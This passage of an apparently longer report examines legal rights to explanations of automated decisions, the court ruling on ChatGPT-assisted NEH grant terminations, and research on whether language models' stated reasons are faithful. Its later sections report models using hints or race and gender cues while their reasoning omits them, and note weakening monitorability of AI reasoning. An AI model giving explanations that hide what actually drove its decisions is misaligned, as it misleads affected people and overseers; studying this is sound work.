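The system must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Hale could use the answer to find out whether the model had made the decision, recommended it or only explained it, but Article 86 does not include a right to contest the decision.

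Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited, partly because it overlaps with the GDPR. That seems right for fully automated decisions. But the GDPR's right to an explanation is weakest when an official does real work before signing a decision, and Article 86 could matter a good deal in those cases.

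Nobody is likely to benefit from the right to an explanation soon, however. The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026, and a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave that date for the right. The technical standards for high-risk systems were running late, so the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The Omnibus neither amends nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so its date is formally still 2 August 2026.

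The postponement delays Article 86 in practice because it covers Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system does. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states while the change was still a proposal, says that provisions such as Article 86 may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect". A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems and that legislators chose to leave Article 86 alone, but this would probably fail because a listed system becomes high-risk only through Article 6.

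Many people will still have no right to an explanation under Article 86 in December 2027. The amended Act covers a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore keep using an older screening tool without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. This exemption may not last long for language models, since companies often replace the underlying model, but the Omnibus does not specify whether doing so is a significant change in design.

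### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One, to Article 22, would have made the contract exception easier for companies to use by letting them automate a decision even if a person could have made it. Digital-rights campaigners objected. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a first compromise draft among member states dropped that change.

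The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The change could return in those talks. For now, Article 22 has not changed since the court decided CK's case.

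### Britain and the United States

Britain has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply whenever the decision involved "no meaningful human involvement", whichever legal basis the organisation relies on. In Britain, Hale would therefore have a right to contest the decision, while her counterpart in Vienna might have to find that right in another law.

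US law gives its clearest rights to people who are refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must either give a refused applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. But under the rule's official commentary, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" may suffice. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. A lender that lets a language model decide therefore has the same problem as the Viennese agency, although its explanation can be much shorter.

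The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute the facts behind such decisions. If someone disputes an entry in her credit report, the company that compiled the report must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete what it cannot verify. The Act also covers reports that employers buy about applicants. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give her a copy.

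In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a company that ranks applicants for employers, arguing that its rankings are reports of this kind. If they are right, an applicant rejected by a screening model would have a report on which to base a challenge, and a chance to correct it before the employer decides. The obvious defence is that such a company only processes information for the employer and does not compile reports. Even if the applicants win, the Act would mainly help people whose reports contain mistakes, and would offer little to someone who was given an unreasonable score based on accurate facts.

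State laws vary widely. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and certain other job decisions, but not to explain the result. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, goes much further. If a company profiles someone to make a significant decision about her, she can question the result, learn the reason and review the data. If the data were wrong, she can have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. She can also ask to be told, where feasible, what she could do to get a different decision in future, so the law gives her recourse as well as a way to contest the decision. Connecticut added similar rights in July 2026.

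From January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will require businesses to explain the logic on request and, with some exceptions, to let people opt out or appeal to a human with the power to change the decision. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so here too a person's involvement can remove these rights.

None of this helps the original Hale, whose dispute is with a state agency over unemployment benefits. The credit statutes do not cover her claim, and these state privacy laws do not apply to government agencies.

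| Law | Who must give reasons | Who must offer review | When the right fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A controller that decides solely by machine, including some scoring companies | The same controller; if a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards | A person plays a real part in the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III | Nobody | In practice, until December 2027, and later for many older systems |
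| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | An organisation that decides without meaningful human involvement | The same organisation | A person is meaningfully involved |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | Nobody | The decision is not about credit |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Nobody, though the person can see the report | The company that compiled the report, for disputed facts | The facts are right but the judgment is poor |
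| Minnesota privacy law | A company that profiles people for significant decisions | The same company, if the data were wrong | The decision-maker is a government agency |
| California rules, from January 2027 | A business that replaces human judgment with automated technology | The same business, unless it offers an opt-out or an exception applies | A person is sufficiently involved, or the decision-maker is a government agency |

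## What did the ChatGPT grant terminations show in court?

In May 2026, a US federal court ruled on a large set of grant terminations that officials had made with the help of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books, archives and exhibitions. In early April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump had set up to cut spending, terminated more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, lost $60,000 in funding for a book about a temple theft. According to her complaint, NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write it.

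The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations sued, as did the Authors Guild and seven grantees. Judge McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, decided both suits in their favour without a trial.

### From a spreadsheet row to a termination

NEH normally awards a grant only after outside experts, its own staff and a council of private citizens have assessed the application. It almost never terminates one. A senior official with about two decades at the agency could recall only a couple of terminations, all involving grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

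In January 2025, the president ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff went through the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience with grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the project descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot".

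Fox next looked for more grants to terminate among those that NEH's staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the agency's spreadsheet, with a fixed prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a factual reply of less than 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and then gave a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications or the experts' reviews. Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale", merged the results with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman.

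The prompt made "Yes" an easy answer because a project only had to relate to DEI "at all", and in practice a general mention of history, culture or identity was often enough. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the reasons, which makes it doubtful that the explanations reflect how ChatGPT reached its verdicts. ChatGPT may have produced hidden reasoning first, but the opinion does not identify the version Fox used.

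Some of the results are hard to connect with any meaning of DEI. The Historic Albany Foundation wanted to restore the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York. ChatGPT's rationale was that the work related to DEI by "preserving and celebrating" the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. For a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, ChatGPT summarised the project and added "#DEI", in a response well over the 120-character limit.

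McMahon also compared two projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature, because it "focuses on veterans". She concluded that ethnicity made the difference. That is very likely, but the projects also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than running one description twice with only the ethnicity changed.

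DOGE cancelled grants even when ChatGPT had answered "No". Its lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, of which 1,057 carried the DEI label. About 400 grantees without the label lost their money because the previous administration had made the award. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. A grantee who proved that ChatGPT had misread her project would probably have lost anyway, like the family in Arunkumar's public housing case. On 1 April, McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose own rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

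### What grantees could find out, and when

Between 1 and 3 April, grantees received almost identical notices. In one version, DOGE wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". Only the application number varied. DOGE had not checked whether any particular grantee had broken the terms. The notice did not mention DEI, DOGE or ChatGPT, and it invited "only urgent questions".

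DOGE staff wrote the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside NEH. McDonald testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. When lawyers showed him some of the rationales, he agreed that they did not identify any DEI component. A grantee who wrote to the address in the notice would therefore have reached McDonald, who could not have told her how DOGE had chosen her grant.

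The plaintiffs sued in May 2025 without knowing this either. In its first ruling that July, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) could describe the notices only as identical emails "purportedly signed" by McDonald. The government then produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, none of which showed how the grants were selected. McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and question officials under oath. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the evidence of the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

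She needed this material for the same reason the *Chenery* rule exists. Without it, she wrote, she could not tell whether the government's stated justifications "reflected its actual decisionmaking".

In July 2025, McMahon thought the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech but not on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. In 2026 they won on both, and also on an equal protection claim they had added after seeing new evidence. Their wins on authority and equal protection thus depended heavily on documents and testimony that they could get only by suing.

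The court never saw some of the messages that Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald sent on Signal, a messaging app, because they had been deleted automatically. The plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalise the government for the deletions. She refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep evidence from them. Losing the messages could have hurt a grantee with a weaker case much more.

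If the Albany foundation had never joined a lawsuit, it might still have learned from NEH staff who was responsible, since two officials emailed individual grantees that DOGE had cancelled their awards. It could have guessed the motive on 20 May 2025, when DOGE posted a list of cancelled grants and promised that future ones would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". A request to NEH under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal agencies' records, might have produced the foundation's line in the spreadsheet, because Fox had sent the lists to McDonald. But McDonald did not know that a chatbot had written it, so NEH could hardly have told the foundation. A request to DOGE would probably have failed, because the government was arguing in another case that the Act did not apply to DOGE.

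The foundation would most likely have learned about the prompt from other people's litigation. In March 2026, almost a year after the notices, the court allowed the scholarly groups to repost videos of the DOGE employees' testimony, according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*.

### The three grounds

McMahon held, first, that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate the grants, because Congress gave the power to award them to NEH's chairperson and no statute gave DOGE any. The government replied that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had decided. But on 31 March, Fox had told McDonald of "pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic to speed things up. The next day, McDonald wrote to Fox, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". McMahon called McDonald's name on the notices "a fig leaf" and, like Judge Smith in Houston,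 looked at who had actually controlled the outcome.

The terminations also violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH grants pay scholars and writers to express their own views, not the government's. A new administration may set different priorities for future grants, but it may not cancel an existing one because it dislikes the viewpoint or because a political opponent's administration awarded it. The government cited cases in which the Supreme Court had let it decline to fund certain activities. McMahon said those cases were different because Congress had set the limits in them, whereas it had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

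On this ground, the grantees did not have to prove that ChatGPT had made mistakes. Officials had ended the grant because they believed the Albany house had something to do with DEI, and that was a violation whether or not they were right. This made the case much easier to win than an ordinary challenge, in which a person has to show that the decision was wrong about them.

The third ground was the guarantee of equal protection that courts read into the Fifth Amendment. If the government classifies by race, it must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. McMahon found that DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to terminate, and that the government could not justify this under any standard. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction. Fox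 testified that it counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

McMahon does not treat the rationales entirely consistently. Early in the opinion, she suspects that ChatGPT produced them to satisfy what Fox seemed to want. Later, she reads hundreds of them as showing that ChatGPT chose a grant solely because of a protected characteristic. If her suspicion is right, the rationales may not reveal what produced the "Yes", so the later reading doesn't follow. Her conclusion still holds because it doesn't depend on ChatGPT alone. Fox wrote the list of search terms himself, and he defended several of the rationales under oath as his own view.

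### Blaming the chatbot

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to lawyers blaming software for invented citations in their briefs. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and used the answers. Fox called ChatGPT an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with its DEI rationale. McMahon wrote that when officials adopt a model's classifications, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

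In *Haghshenas*, the official's responsibility for the decision made the software irrelevant. McMahon concluded nearly the opposite, that because the decision was the government's, the words in the rationale column were too, and the plaintiffs could use them as evidence of its motives. Her approach is more useful to a person contesting a decision, since an agency that copies a model's reasons into its files then has to answer for them. Under her approach, a more careful human check might not have saved the terminations either. Fox agreed with the rationales that lawyers read to him, which made the government's position worse.

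### The claim the court left open

The plaintiffs had also argued that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", which the Administrative Procedure Act forbids. McMahon did not decide this claim, because the plaintiffs could get the same relief on the other grounds and because two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear such claims about grants. The Authors Guild itself conceded that the cases the government cited appeared to rule the claim out for now.

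This was the claim that would have tested the method itself. To decide it, McMahon would probably have had to say whether an agency acts rationally when it sorts grants using an undefined term, a one-line prompt and descriptions that nobody checks against the applications. She criticised all of this but set no standard for how an agency must prompt, test or supervise a language model, and she did not apply the *Mathews* factors.

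The ruling therefore does not forbid decisions by language models. If Fox had sorted the grants by hand using the same criteria, he would have broken the law in the same three ways. If NEH's chairperson used a model to find grantees who had failed to file required reports, none of the three grounds would obviously apply. Those grounds would not help Hale either, because her state's agency has the authority to rule on her claim and nothing suggests that it denied her benefits because of her opinions or her race. If the problem is simply that a model treated a false statement as true, she needs a due process claim or a claim of arbitrary action under her state's law.

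### Remedy and appeal

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. She also barred it from ending the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. Because she certified a class action, the order covers grantees who never sued, and the government must notify everyone affected. But she did not order the government to pay anyone, and grantees who want to enforce a right to the money may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims. NEH can also still end a grant for lawful reasons specific to that grant.

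The government appealed, and in November 2026 the case was still before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that the Supreme Court declined that month to hear a dispute over two other attempts to cut research grants on DEI grounds, both involving University of California researchers. The refusal sets no precedent, so the Second Circuit can still reverse McMahon on any of the three grounds.

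## Are the model's stated reasons its real ones?

The grantees could question Fox under oath about whether he agreed with ChatGPT's rationales, but Hale may have nobody to question. If a model wrote both her denial and the reasons for it, the letter is her main evidence of why she lost, and she cannot tell from reading it whether the stated reasons led to the denial. The letter says she left voluntarily, which could be true and relevant without having affected the model's output.

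### Planting a cue

Researchers test whether explanations are faithful by adding or changing one factor and running the model again. If the decisions change, they check whether the explanations mention that factor. Suppose Hale's agency adds a note to her file that a supervisor considers the claim weak, and denials rise from 70 to 95 in every 100 runs. The note has influenced the model, so if the letters still cite only her voluntary departure, they are unfaithful.

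Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this method for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues in test questions, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was correct. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), these suggestions shifted the models' answers significantly but did not appear in the visible reasoning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they checked whether a model's reasoning mentioned a hint when the model had relied on it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the reasoning often mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints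 in this question" while using one.

More recent figures look better, at least for someone who can see the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not. In another 11.8 percent, neither did. Someone who saw only the answers would therefore have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 12 percent for someone who also saw the reasoning.

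These figures don't prove that models have become more faithful since 2025, because the models and hints differ from those Chen and colleagues used. The gap between a model's thinking and its answer is more informative, and it matters to Hale because a denial letter is an answer. If her agency stored the thinking, that text is much more likely than the letter to mention whatever influenced the model.

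How a cue reaches the model also affects whether the model discloses its influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on material that revealed somebody's preferences. All 15 were less likely to disclose that they were following a preference when they had to infer it, and also when another program supplied it instead of the user. Agencies' software often supplies documents this way, and documents imply a great deal that they do not state. The experiment tested preferences, not disputed facts, so nobody knows how far its results apply to a benefits file. But they suggest that tests with blunt hints overstate how often models would disclose such influences in practice.

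Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train some models to keep it short, which may make their stated reasons less reliable. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that after such training, a model's reasoning was usually a poorer guide to its answers on related questions. The reasoning still mentioned biasing factors about as often as before, except in some models whose reasoning had shrunk the most. According to the British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitoring relies partly on visible reasoning, so stored reasoning may also become less useful as evidence.

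Researchers need many runs of each version of a file to test whether a cue affects the verdict. With a 70–30 split in verdicts on Hale's file, two runs of the same text disagree 42 percent of the time, so one changed verdict doesn't show that the cue had an effect. Explanations also vary between runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat the output of one run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

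*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right if we ask only whether the written steps contributed to the answer. The model might really have weighed Hale's dates and her reasons for leaving, even if the supervisor's remark decided the outcome. But Hale most needs to know about the remark, because it is the part she can object to.

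### The hiring experiment

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a more realistic test than exam questions with hints. They told models to act as screening agents and decide whether to interview each candidate. They used real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or White, male or female. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

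In this simple version, the instruction worked. For four open-weight models, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the name of a company such as Meta or General Motors, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent.

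With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no immediately. Requiring them to reason first removed the gap, but it came back with the top-10-percent instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The largest gaps were about 12 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language in Meta's description, which they had suspected was the cause.

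Removing names from résumés would not have solved the problem. When the researchers added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory.

In the settings with significant gaps, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention the signal for any of them. Chance would not produce such a one-sided gap, so at least some of the reasoning left out a factor that affected the decision. If the software drew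 outputs at random, some of the 63 changes may still have been chance, and in those cases the reasoning had no demographic influence to mention.

A rejected man in this experiment would have received a plausible explanation citing weaknesses in his résumé. He could have answered every point in it without addressing the reason he had the best grounds to contest.

### Editing a concept out of the model

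Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the four open-weight models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, and moving the activations along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. To find the direction for race, for example, the researchers averaged the activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, then subtracted one average from the other. They rescaled the result to get a direction *u* of length one.

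For any activation *v*, the product ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction. Let *b* be the midpoint between the two groups. The edit replaces *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

which puts every candidate at the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to *u* alone. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every word-piece and at every layer, or stage of processing.

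The gaps fell below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 in all of them. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction in invented texts that had nothing to do with colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and not just responding to its prestige. The edit did little damage in three of the four models, whose scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but the fourth, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7 points.

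The researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than finding a pattern in the activations that merely accompanies biased decisions. The edit accounts for most of the race and gender gaps in these models. But it explains very little about any one rejection, because it leaves the candidate's skills and experience untouched, and those presumably drive most decisions. The edit also requires access to the activations, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet normally doesn't have. The researchers did not edit the three commercial models either.

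### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Unlike Karvonen and Marks, a person contesting a decision often doesn't know what to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes concepts that might affect the outcome, such as religion or tone. For each concept, the software writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasizes the concept and one that downplays it, and the model under test decides both.

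Let *D*⁺ be the number of applications that the model accepts only in the first version and *D*⁻ the number it accepts only in the second. If the concept doesn't matter, random variation should produce roughly equal numbers of each. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test, checks whether the difference is too large to be chance. The effect size is (*D*⁺ − *D*⁻)/*n*, where *n* is the number of applications. The researchers report a concept as an "unverbalized bias" if its effect is significant and the reasoning cites it as a justification in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

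Each of seven models tested on hiring, loans and university admissions was influenced by at least one concept that its reasoning mostly left out. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. Given two applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

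The search also found factors that earlier audits had not looked for. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't mention languages, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. "Bias" here means only a systematic effect. A lender might defend a preference for formal writing, but it would struggle to do so if it never mentioned that preference in its letters.

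Models differ a good deal in what they mention. GPT-4.1 brought up one concept related to race in 6 percent of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5 percent. But Grok sometimes wrote that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark does not show whether the background affected the decision, so a mention can be as hard to interpret as an omission.

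To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The search caught 85 percent of these planted biases. It can only test concepts the first model proposes, and it is better at showing that a factor matters in general than at identifying whom it affected. On 2,500 loan applications, an effect of 3.7 percentage points means about 90 more approvals. The researchers ran each version only once, so they cannot tell which applicants owed their result to religion and which to chance.

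### Explanations that help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests like these check only for failures. In their view, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as those of an employee who might leave a company or a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. An observer then predicted the model's answer for a real profile that differed from the original in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

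If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, their measure is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

or the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who goes from 80 percent to 86 percent has gained 30 percent of what was available. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations helped, by between 11 and 37 percent on this measure. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. So the explanations were not just sensible guesses that any good model could have made.

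This is evidence in favour of stated reasons, and it is compatible with the hiring results because an explanation can convey the main criteria a model applies and still omit one improper factor that matters in a few cases. If Hale's letter stresses that she did not ask for another shift, she has some reason to think that affected the model's decision, but no reason to conclude that her employer's false statement made no difference.

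The observers were five other language models, not people, and even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

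When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex or race did not make a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used complicated factors, more than a tendency to conceal sensitive ones. That is reassuring, but it would be little help to someone disputing a benefits decision, since those disputes are usually about the complicated factors.

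In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to check explanations. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did. To test whether the names "max" and "min" in the code caused the error, an investigating program replaced them with "a" and "b". The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Explaining one behaviour takes the program 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars. The researchers rely only on the measured effect of each change. They do not treat the program's explanations as the truth, because many probably miss other causes.

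### Tracing the steps inside

Attribution graphs aim to show how a model got from a particular input to a particular output. A single neuron in a language model usually serves several unrelated functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using components, called features, that people can interpret more easily. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The graph shows which features were active and how strongly each influenced later ones.

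In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a replacement model of 30 million features to graph how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the original model output "Sacramento".

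The same methods revealed an unfaithful explanation of simple addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the model estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give the correct answer, 95. But if someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the one, and add the tens. It presumably learned to explain sums from what people write about them, but learned to calculate them in a different way. Nothing suggests an attempt to deceive. A benefits model could likewise have learned what denial letters say without learning to report how it reached a denial.

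*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post on the same research, describes a case closer to Hale's. In one calculation, the model settled on its final number first and then worked out steps leading to it. Anyone reading those steps would have thought they produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. They leave part of the computation as unexplained error, and they don't explain the attention patterns, which govern how the model moves information from one part of the text to another. But a benefits claimant may want to know why the model attended to one document in the file over another.

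More recently, Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a certain change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Some versions of the predictor could also use one of three related tools that describe the other model's activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their descriptions usually included both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. The researchers did not test attribution graphs, and they barred interventions because those would have amounted to running the experiment. If an agency can rerun a claimant's case, the rerun is better evidence than any of these tools provide.

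### Training a model to report on itself

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own random preferences. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat, and the researchers gave him a weight between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The models saw his choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, then compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its decisions.

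The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and proportion. Versions that had not learned the preferences scored close to zero, so the models were not relying on common sense about what buyers like. Training the models on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not in those examples. It also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o.

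GPT-4o's reports about its own preferences at first accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the weights it actually gave different attributes, and later for about half. These shares are squared correlations. The later result is respectable, since the best correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80, which equals a share of about 64%. But the weights came from simple choices with five numerical attributes, and no one has shown that a model can report how it weighed a claimant's word against an employer's.

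Plunkett and colleagues compared models' reports with their behaviour but did not intervene in the models. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, also intervened. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to say whether its answer would change if someone removed a cue from the prompt. The training examples described the model's original behaviour, but training changed that behaviour slightly, so some examples were no longer accurate. When the old and new behaviour differed, the model's reports matched the new behaviour in 79 percent of cases with exam hints, 82 percent with moral judgments and 63 percent with refusals. The reports followed the new behaviour only if the training also discouraged changes in behaviour.

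The researchers then copied activations from one prompt into another. Changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its report. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 when the researchers had not discouraged changes in behaviour. This suggests that the trained model uses some of the same internal computations to decide and to report. If the result holds for larger models, an agency could update its model without making all its self-explanation training obsolete.

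Researchers disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour, and found that another model with the same training data predicted those effects just as well. Mayne and colleagues found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves, but they compared explanations from models without such training, so the two results do not directly conflict. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak observers. They misled strong observers because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and a tribunal would find such explanations especially persuasive.

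### What could a tribunal rely on?

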